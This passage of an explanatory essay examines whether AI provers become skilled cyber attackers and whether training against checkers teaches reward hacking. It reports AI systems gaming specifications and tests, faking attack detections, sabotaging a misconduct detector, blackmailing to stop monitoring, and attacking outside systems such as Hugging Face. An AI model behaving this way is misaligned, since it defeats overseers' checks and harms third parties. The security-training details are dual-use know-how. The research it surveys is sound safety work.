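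If the long message gets through, the program writes 56 cells too many and may just crash. An attacker who wants more than a crash has to control what goes into those cells and know what the program keeps there. Operating systems make this harder by shuffling the layout of memory. The attacker also has to find a live machine running the faulty version, get past its other defences, and reach something worth stealing without being caught. Proving that a laboratory copy of Signal is insecure involves none of this work. Tests of general models on complete attacks are much better evidence about these later steps.

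Many attacks don't depend on a flaw in verified code. An attacker might guess a password, trick an employee into revealing one, or find a database left open to the internet. The Signal proofs don't protect against any of these. Tom's Hardware points out that they also wouldn't detect a malicious version of the app with extra code to copy messages.

Flaws can also occur in unverified code that ships in the same product as verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Whichever company is right, a vulnerability in either the verified or the unverified code would expose users of the libraries.

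A specification can also be wrong in a way that helps an attacker. In a gift card task in *FCP*, both systems that turned the instructions into formal requirements misread them in the same way. The code then passed a proof of every requirement, including the misread one. A customer who noticed the mistake could exploit it without violating anything the proof covered.

An attacker has a large advantage over a prover because a single working input is enough, even if the attacker can't explain why it works or a thousand others failed. A prover may still save an attacker time by showing which parts of a program are sound and finding rare cases that testing would miss. It is most useful against software that others have already tested heavily.

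### Could a superhuman prover break encryption?

All of this concerns mistakes in programs. Encryption also rests on mathematical assumptions, which could be false even if every line of code is correct.

The RSA cipher, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from a product hundreds of digits long, or proved that no such way exists. A proof that factoring is hard in the sense cryptographers need would also settle P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems.

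Cryptographers usually prove a protocol secure by connecting it to a problem of this kind. For any attacker $A$ on the protocol, they construct a program $B$ that uses $A$ to attack the underlying problem, and they show that

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{protocol}}(A)\;\le\;\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{problem}}(B)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Adv}$ measures how much an attacker improves on guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number. If no practical program can solve the problem, nobody can break the protocol either. But if somebody finds a fast way to solve it, the inequality remains true but no longer shows that the protocol is secure.

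The relation between proof and counterexample changes here, because a counterexample to "no fast method breaks this" is a method rather than an input. A proof can show that something exists without giving any practical way to find it. For example, SHA3-256 turns a message of any length into a 256-bit string. There are twice as many 257-bit messages as 256-bit strings, so at least two messages must produce the same string. A prover could write this short argument in Lean today. Yet nobody has published two such messages, and finding them by the standard general method would take about $2^{128}$ attempts.

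The Riemann hypothesis shows another way that proving a theorem differs from finding an attack. Many people associate it with encryption because it concerns prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, recently found a proof with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The theorem itself gives attackers nothing new, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. Anyone with a factoring method that relied on it could have run that method before the proof.

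The proof might still contain ideas that lead to new attacks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Mathematicians will need months to find out what this proof contains.

OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to cryptography. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false unknowns. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed $\delta$ above zero for which every method needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. A disproof means that for every such $\delta$, some method needs fewer steps.

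People can translate finding a cipher's key into a puzzle of this kind, but the translation may have many unknowns. With 10,000 unknowns, a method that took $2^{n/50}$ steps would need $2^{200}$ steps, while trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes only $2^{128}$. A smaller $\delta$ would reduce the $2^{200}$, but the theorem doesn't limit the overhead that such a method might add, so the theorem's practical importance depends on the details of the algorithm.

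Factoring is a reassuring precedent. The best known general method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, already takes far less than exponential time. For a 2,048-bit number its standard estimate, leaving out lower-order terms, is

$$\exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)\approx 2^{117}$$

Trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take about $2^{1024}$ steps. The faster method forced people to use longer keys, but it did not make RSA useless.

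A less comforting precedent comes from 2022, when the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core, and they found it by seeing how to apply a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. A system that knows the whole literature and can try thousands of combinations of known results might be good at finding such attacks, particularly against newer schemes that fewer people have studied.

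Developers could also train a system to attack ciphers directly. Factoring has an ideal verifier, because a program can choose two primes, give the model their product and check the answer with one multiplication. But if the number is large enough to protect real secrets, every attempt fails, so the model gets no reward and learns nothing. It can factor small numbers, but existing methods can too, and what it learns there may not work on larger ones. Rewarding faster methods on medium-sized numbers would give it something to improve on. This might work, since similar training has already sped up sorting and matrix multiplication.

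None of the 2026 mathematical results described so far is an attack on a cipher that people use. For years, researchers have trained neural networks to attack deliberately weakened ciphers, but these are much easier to break than the full versions. The lack of a public break is only modest evidence that no AI system can find one, because a company or intelligence agency that found one might keep it secret.

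Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. That would be reassuring about many other dangers, but it would offer little reassurance about cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, which is mostly mathematics and coding.

A broken cipher would be much harder to repair than an overflow. Every system that used it would have to switch to another, and anyone who had recorded old messages encrypted with it could read them. Signal has been making such a switch since 2023 to prepare for quantum computers. Its newer design, PQXDH, combines older and newer methods, so an attacker should have to break both to read messages. The protection is incomplete because, as Libnanews notes, PQXDH still relies on an older assumption to confirm who is at each end.

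## Does skill at proofs and code become skill at cyber attack?

A good prover can find flaws almost by definition, but most of the work of an attack comes after that. Until early 2026, AI systems were poor at this later work. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that could find flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. Anthropic says the ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, but it may instead have come from training the model directly on security tasks.

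If attack skill comes with general progress, a developer who trains a prover only on proofs and ordinary programs may accidentally create a capable attacker. If it comes mainly from training on security tasks, leaving those tasks out will make the prover much less dangerous, at least until somebody trains it further.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's own tests show the jump most clearly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models had to turn bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

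A second test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause at each of about 7,000 entry points, from tier 1, an ordinary crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than the roughly ninetyfold rise in Firefox exploits.

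Some of the bugs that Mythos Preview found are ones that an attempted proof would also expose. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends over a network, and the numbers start again from 0 when they get too large, so it needs a special rule to decide which of two numbers comes first. If the numbers were single bytes, the rule would be

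$$a \text{ comes before } b \;\iff\; (a-b)\bmod 256\,\ge\,128$$

This works if the two numbers are close together. For example, 10 comes before 14, because $10-14=-4$, which wraps round to 252. But 138 comes before 10, because $138-10=128$, and also after 14, because $14-138=-124$, which wraps round to 132. Part of OpenBSD's code was safe only if no number could be both before the first of two values and after the second. Because of a missing check, an outsider could send such a number and crash the machine. Anyone trying to prove the code safe would have had to rule out this case, and would have failed. The search that found the bug took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000 in total.

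*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

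Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

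### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating how good its Mythos model was at cyber attack. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It found a large advance in exploiting flaws but could not tell how large the advance in finding them was.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index of skill at exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributes sceptics' claim that the two models were equally good partly to results from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near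 the maximum. The stronger version, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April, finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas Mythos Preview had never finished it in the AI Security Institute's first evaluation.

Two newer benchmarks start from known flaws, so they measure exploit writing without much searching for flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's results on both in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Every model compared could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did this in any case in the same setup.

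ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with two hours for each flaw and standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those. Anthropic's researchers ran the Claude models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but people outside the company helped design the benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

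The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. After Anthropic's partners got access to its model, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The security company AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

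Curl was probably the hardest test of Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. It is a heavily audited program for transferring data, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for bugs. The model found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that its findings were better than those of the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies less in finding flaws than in judging how serious they are and raising fewer false alarms.

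Provers and attackers share the skill of finding flaws, and AI systems were already good at that before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits, which depends much less on skill at proof. It is therefore weak evidence that skill at proof alone becomes skill at attack.

### General progress or direct training?

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

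The word "explicitly" allows for incidental training in security. A news item, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, omits it and makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Ordinary coding work includes tracking down crashes and fixing vulnerabilities, so a developer could give a model plenty of relevant practice without setting out to train an attacker. General language models also learn from huge collections of text, which probably include security manuals and accounts of old attacks. Even if Anthropic's statement is accurate, we can't infer from it whether a system trained only on proofs and ordinary programs would become skilled at cyber attack.

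Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview directly on security tasks, which suit automatic reward well. A program can usually check whether an attack worked, even if the attack was very hard to find. Crash detectors are especially reliable. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Open-source software provides a very large supply of targets, and a company that trains coding agents already has isolated computers for them to practise on. Large jumps in a single skill have also often come from training on that skill. Adding security tasks would have been a natural step for Anthropic and could explain most of the jump. But this is an inference from the pattern of scores, because Anthropic has not published what it trained Mythos Preview on.

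The scores only partly support the claim that Mythos Preview improved much less in other fields. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post from a security company, reports that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell by about two-thirds, though the gain in score looks modest because there was little room left to improve. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write out full proofs, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. The model's system card, Anthropic's published safety assessment, also reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

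The same model therefore improved sharply at both proofs and cyber attack. This fits Anthropic's explanation better than a jump in security alone would have, but it doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic may also have trained the model on contest mathematics, and each jump could then have come from its own training.

A sudden jump is also weaker evidence of direct training than it seems. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps in a row, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and it can't recover from a mistake. The chance of success is then

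$$P(\text{success})=p^{20}$$

At $p=0.8$ this is about 1%, and at $p=0.95$ it is about 36%. A moderate improvement in every step therefore looks like a new ability if we see only whether the whole task succeeds. The formula exaggerates the effect because real models can retry, but the simulated company network shows something similar. The average number of completed steps rose by less than 40%, from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers went from none to 3 out of 10.

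A third explanation lies between the other two. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a Substack commentary, suggests that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview heavily on coding tasks with flawed automatic tests. Models would earn rewards by finding those flaws, which would teach them to look for weaknesses in systems generally. The idea is plausible, but the commentator offers it as speculation.

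These explanations lead to different predictions for a prover trained only on proofs and ordinary code:

| Explanation | What should happen to the prover |
|---|---|
| General progress | Its exploit writing improves as its coding, reasoning and autonomy improve |
| Direct security training | It finds flaws but rarely exploits them, until somebody adds security tasks |
| Practice at beating flawed tests | It learns less about attack from Lean's kernel than from test suites with more gaps |

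General progress could also make direct training more effective, because reinforcement learning helps only with tasks that the model sometimes solves. If a model writes a working exploit once in 200 attempts, roughly as Opus 4.6 did on Firefox, and gets 16 attempts at each task, it will succeed at least once on only about one task in 13. General progress would raise that share, and direct training could then improve the skill quickly. In that case, leaving out security tasks would still help, but the more the prover's general ability improved, the more effective those tasks would be if somebody added them later.

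### An open model trained to trigger bugs

Anthropic's training mix is secret, but the Chinese company Xiaomi has described its own in detail. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) reports training a family of open-weight models on security tasks along with coding, office work and visual design.

In each security task, the model receives the source code and a compiled copy of a program with a known bug. It has to construct an input that triggers the bug. OSS-Fuzz supplied tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, far more than were available for any other kind of security task.

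A large program can often crash in dozens of ways, so rewarding any crash would teach the model to look for the easiest one. Xiaomi's verifier compares the new crash report with the original on two points, the type of bug and the place in the code where the crash happened. For an input $x$ and a target bug $b$, the reward is

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{type}(x)=\mathrm{type}(b)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{place}(x)=\mathrm{place}(b)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

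If the original report describes an overflow in the function that reads image headers, an overflow in the function that reads colours earns no reward. The comparison simply matches text, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

The team rejected two other verifiers. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, accepts an input if it crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. That test rejects correct answers if the original repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the versions can also change the result. The other verifier, a language model acting as judge, is unreliable here because it gives different verdicts on the same input.

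The rest of the training follows the usual loop, with 16 attempts per task and the group-relative formula. Only 4% of the tasks were about security, while 68% were about coding. Each update to the weights used 1,568 tasks, so it included about 63 security tasks and roughly 1,000 attempts at them. The whole reinforcement learning run cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash.

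| Benchmark (scores in %) | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known bug | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| ExploitGym: write a working exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| ExploitBench: complete stages of a browser exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| DeepSWE: long programming tasks | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

V2.6 Pro did about as well on ExploitGym as Mythos Preview, which succeeded 157 times (17.5%), though different teams ran the tests and the settings may have differed. A training recipe that includes a small amount of documented security training can therefore reach this level.

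The table can't show how much of the gain came from the security tasks, because V2.5 and V2.6 are different generations and ordinary programming also improved greatly between them. CyberGym measures almost exactly what Xiaomi rewarded, so a high score was to be expected. Xiaomi also corrected some faulty test cases, which makes its CyberGym scores hard to compare with other companies'.

The exploit scores are more informative, because the security tasks that *MiMo-V2.6* describes reward a model only for triggering a bug, not for exploiting it. Some of the exploit skill probably came from combining practice at triggering bugs with better general coding. But the models also learned from worked examples before and after reinforcement learning, and those examples may have included exploits.

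Flash and Pro both learned to trigger known bugs almost perfectly, but Pro, which has about three times as many weights, wrote nearly three times as many working exploits. Both trained on the same kinds of task, so the extra exploit skill seems to depend on something about the larger model. The difference is barely visible on ordinary coding tests such as DeepSWE, where the two models scored 71.9% and 67.9%. A developer who watched only a new prover's coding scores could therefore miss a large increase in its ability to attack.

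Xiaomi ran something closer to a controlled experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which is open and has 9 billion weights. The model scored 5.7% on Xiaomi's internal test of triggering bugs, and 31.3% after learning from examples written by MiMo. Xiaomi then gave one copy reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks and nothing else, and its score rose to 47.0%. Because only this last step separates the two scores, the 15.7-point gain is good evidence that training directly on security tasks works, at least for tasks like those in training.

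Another copy of the same model trained only on about 3,000 coding tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.1% to 66.2%. Xiaomi's published results don't include this copy's score on the security test, which would have shown how much ordinary coding practice helps with triggering bugs.

An independent team used a training mixture with far more security tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) trained three open-weight models to imitate 164,269 recorded solutions, 136,092 of them to security and hardware tasks and 28,177 to ordinary coding tasks. Success rates rose by an average of about 24% on CyberGym and 10% on hacking puzzles. This fits the direct-training explanation, but the models learned from both kinds of task together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gains. The seven-person team was also reporting on its own models, and those models learned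 by imitation rather than reinforcement.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a test of a narrow Lean prover on security tasks. There also seems to be no public comparison of how well copies of the same model attack after each is trained on proofs, code or security, so the dispute rests on comparisons between models that differ in many ways at once.

Such an experiment would need a control copy that gets the same amount of training on something unrelated, since any extra practice with tools might help a little. If $S$ is a copy's score on a security test, the share of the benefit that a developer gets without using any security tasks is

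$$T=\frac{S_{\text{proofs}}-S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{security}}-S_{\text{control}}}$$

A $T$ near 0 would mean that leaving out security tasks keeps a prover from learning much about attack, and a $T$ near 1 would mean that leaving them out achieves almost nothing. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for ordinary code. In Xiaomi's small experiment, using the starting model in place of the control, the denominator is 15.7 points. If the copy trained on code had scored 39% on the security test, $T$ would have been about 0.5.

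The ratio would probably differ between skills, so researchers would have to measure finding a flaw, triggering it, exploiting it and taking over a network separately. Proof training should help most with finding and triggering flaws. A single average could hide a prover that finds flaws very well but can't exploit them, and another AI system or a human expert could then exploit the flaws it found.

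The prover could also score low because it has not learned to apply its ability to security tasks. A mathematician may do badly on a first hacking puzzle and then improve very fast. To test this, researchers could train the proof-trained copy and the control copy on the same small set of security tasks and see which learns faster. If the proof-trained copy does, its low initial score is little protection against someone willing to train it further.

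Training in mathematics might also help with attack by teaching a model to keep a long argument consistent and notice when an assumption fails. Finding the OpenBSD bug needed that kind of reasoning. Mythos Preview improved sharply at both proof and attack, which fits this idea, but only a comparison between copies trained with and without mathematics could separate the effect of that training from the effects of more computing, better coding or a larger model.

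The experiment would also need a fair test for specialised provers. AlphaProof can output only Lean tactics, so it would score zero on the simulated company network however well it reasons. A better test would be to translate programs with hidden flaws into Lean and have AlphaProof try to prove or disprove that they are safe. It might do well at that and still be unable to carry out an attack by itself.

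The evidence from Mythos Preview and MiMo applies more directly to provers built on general language models. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, runs on Gemini, so whatever attack skills Gemini has are present regardless of the proof tasks it is given. Its developer can't keep it harmless just by choosing harmless proof tasks, and would need to test its attack skills separately, including after a little security training.

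## Does training against a checker teach a system to cheat the checker?

Training against a checker can teach a system to cheat it, even if nobody steals the system or asks it for anything harmful. If a model happens to find a way to pass the check without doing the task, training will make it use that method more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that learns to do this may also start to misbehave outside its training tasks.

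### How much reward goes to wrong answers

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and the verifier wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the others. If it never rejects a correct answer, the share of all rewards that goes to false passes is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-p)}{p+\varepsilon(1-p)}$$

A verifier with $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ catches 199 of every 200 wrong answers. On a task with $p=1\%$, 100,000 attempts include 1,000 correct answers, which all pass, and 99,000 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. False passes therefore account for 495 of the 1,495 rewards, about a third.

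| Attempts that are correct | Share of rewards earned by false passes ($\varepsilon=0.5\%$) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

Cheats make up the largest share of passes on the hardest tasks, and on an impossible task every pass is a cheat. The group-relative formula makes this worse because it gives rare passes the largest advantage, whether or not they are genuine. Developers can drop tasks that the model almost never passes, as Leanabell-Prover's did, but a superhuman prover has to learn from very hard tasks at some point.

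The formula also treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, while a model in training may learn to raise it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded a particular trigger word, and after training only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. The trigger word did more harm because a model can learn to write it, whereas it can't learn to cause random mistakes. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

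### Proof checkers

Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that presents automatic rewards as nearly eliminating reward hacking, since a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is close to true of a proof checker's kernel, which very rarely passes an invalid proof, but the kernel will accept a valid proof of a wrong or empty statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them. The auditors proved 398 of these defects mechanically.

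*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, shows how such statements affect training. Tan trained a small open model to write verified Dafny programs, and its average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 is a full pass. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model's program always returned 0. Another task's specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

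Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan had another AI model grade the specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149. On those tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores don't measure how much the first model had cheated. A larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and try again did better, verifying about 31% of the held-out tasks within four attempts.

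A model that can edit the whole file has two more direct ways to cheat. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, describe them as changing the specification and assuming what the proof was supposed to establish. Their training environment checks for both and can overrule the verifier:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
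| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

The model wrote verified programs for 93.5% of held-out Dafny tasks, up from 66.1%. Partial credit explains most of this gain, since the model reached only 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward. The result shows that a prover can improve quickly with an audit in place, but it doesn't measure how much cheating the audit prevented.

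The audit compares the submitted specification with the original, so it would still accept the cowbell program. The problem is worse if the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training models to write specifications, with no reward for empty ones. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a useful one that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

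### Test suites and attack detectors

Test suites pass more wrong answers than proof kernels do, because they check only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, the attack found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Training against a checker with these gaps doesn't always teach a model to cheat. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two groups of copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, with the analysis planned in advance. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 stricter tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points.

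Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% were wrong, and many of the rest exposed faults in the tests. False passes did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded ordinary errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in them. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

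Stronger agents can do much more when asked to cheat. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three leading models look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing them. The models succeeded on 409, or 22%. This measures their ability to cheat when told to, not how often they would cheat unprompted.

Detectors of successful attacks can also fail badly if the agent controls what they check. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to find flaws that would let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. A simple verifier checked whether a script ran. The agent claimed 111 flaws, but only 10 were real. In the false cases, it had changed the application under test, triggered the detector directly, or used privileges that a real attacker would not have. Lyu and colleagues then replayed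 each claimed attack in a fresh copy that the agent couldn't touch, and found no false passes in their evaluation.

Crash detectors can be much more reliable, as the 112 real Firefox bugs suggest, but they need the same separation from the model. A model that can only submit an input has fewer ways to fake a crash than one that can also change the program or the detector.

Zeng and colleagues also started with this kind of separation. They then had a weaker AI model repeatedly attack each verifier and repair the gaps it found, while other checks made sure honest solutions still passed. They tested the resulting verifiers on 102 tasks with the stronger Claude Opus 5.

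| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | Verifier separated | Verifier also repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, without seeing the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs helped a great deal, but much of the remaining protection depended on keeping the verifier's code secret. Secrecy is a poor defence against a superhuman coder, which might work out what the code does from its own successes and failures. A proof kernel is less vulnerable because its users don't rely on secrecy, but they should still recheck finished proofs with a separate checker that the prover never trained against. Otherwise, any kernel bug that the prover was rewarded for exploiting in training could also let a false proof through in use.

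### Does learned cheating spread?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, is the best-known study of this question. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

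The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with the safety study's own code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. They had not trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming work.

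One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to say in the training instructions that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it shows much less misconduct elsewhere. Strict warnings against cheating increased that misconduct. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Anthropic says it already uses this method to train Claude. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training.

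In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently got similar results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it had to cheat to pass. In simulated scenarios, models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Misconduct stayed low in models trained with permission to cheat and in models trained on a repaired version of the problems with no known ways to cheat.

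Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model beforehand that cheating is harmless, using about 56,000 artificial documents. The model then defended this view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

Other results are weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with several open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. They say this is hard to interpret because misconduct was rare on most of their tests and the error bars were wide. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a LessWrong post, reports that their models learned to cheat consistently but misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. In the post's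 own results, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone cheated without severe misconduct.

Anthropic had first trained its model on documents about cheating, which might explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Jose and Stastny saw misconduct spread when they gave their model hints only in its instructions. The spread is probably real, but it seems to depend on the model and the training setup in ways nobody can yet predict.

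Inoculation prompting may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if its meaning was harmless or the opposite of those instructions. These experiments were small and trained models to imitate examples. The effect was weaker when a model learned from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning. Anthropic separately found that longer training sometimes reduced the benefit of inoculation.

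### Cheating by stronger agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. This happened during a test rather than during training, so the incident alone can't show where the behaviour came from.

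In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) let a model of the same class as Claude Opus learn to cheat, using 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to get answers, even after describing those systems as real. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that this training caused the change.

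The misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study. The model behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. This narrowness also made the misconduct hard to catch with ordinary safety tests. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the recent security incidents.

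Anthropic has had incidents of its own. In a later assessment, it says that its pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It is repairing or removing the environments that reward misconduct.

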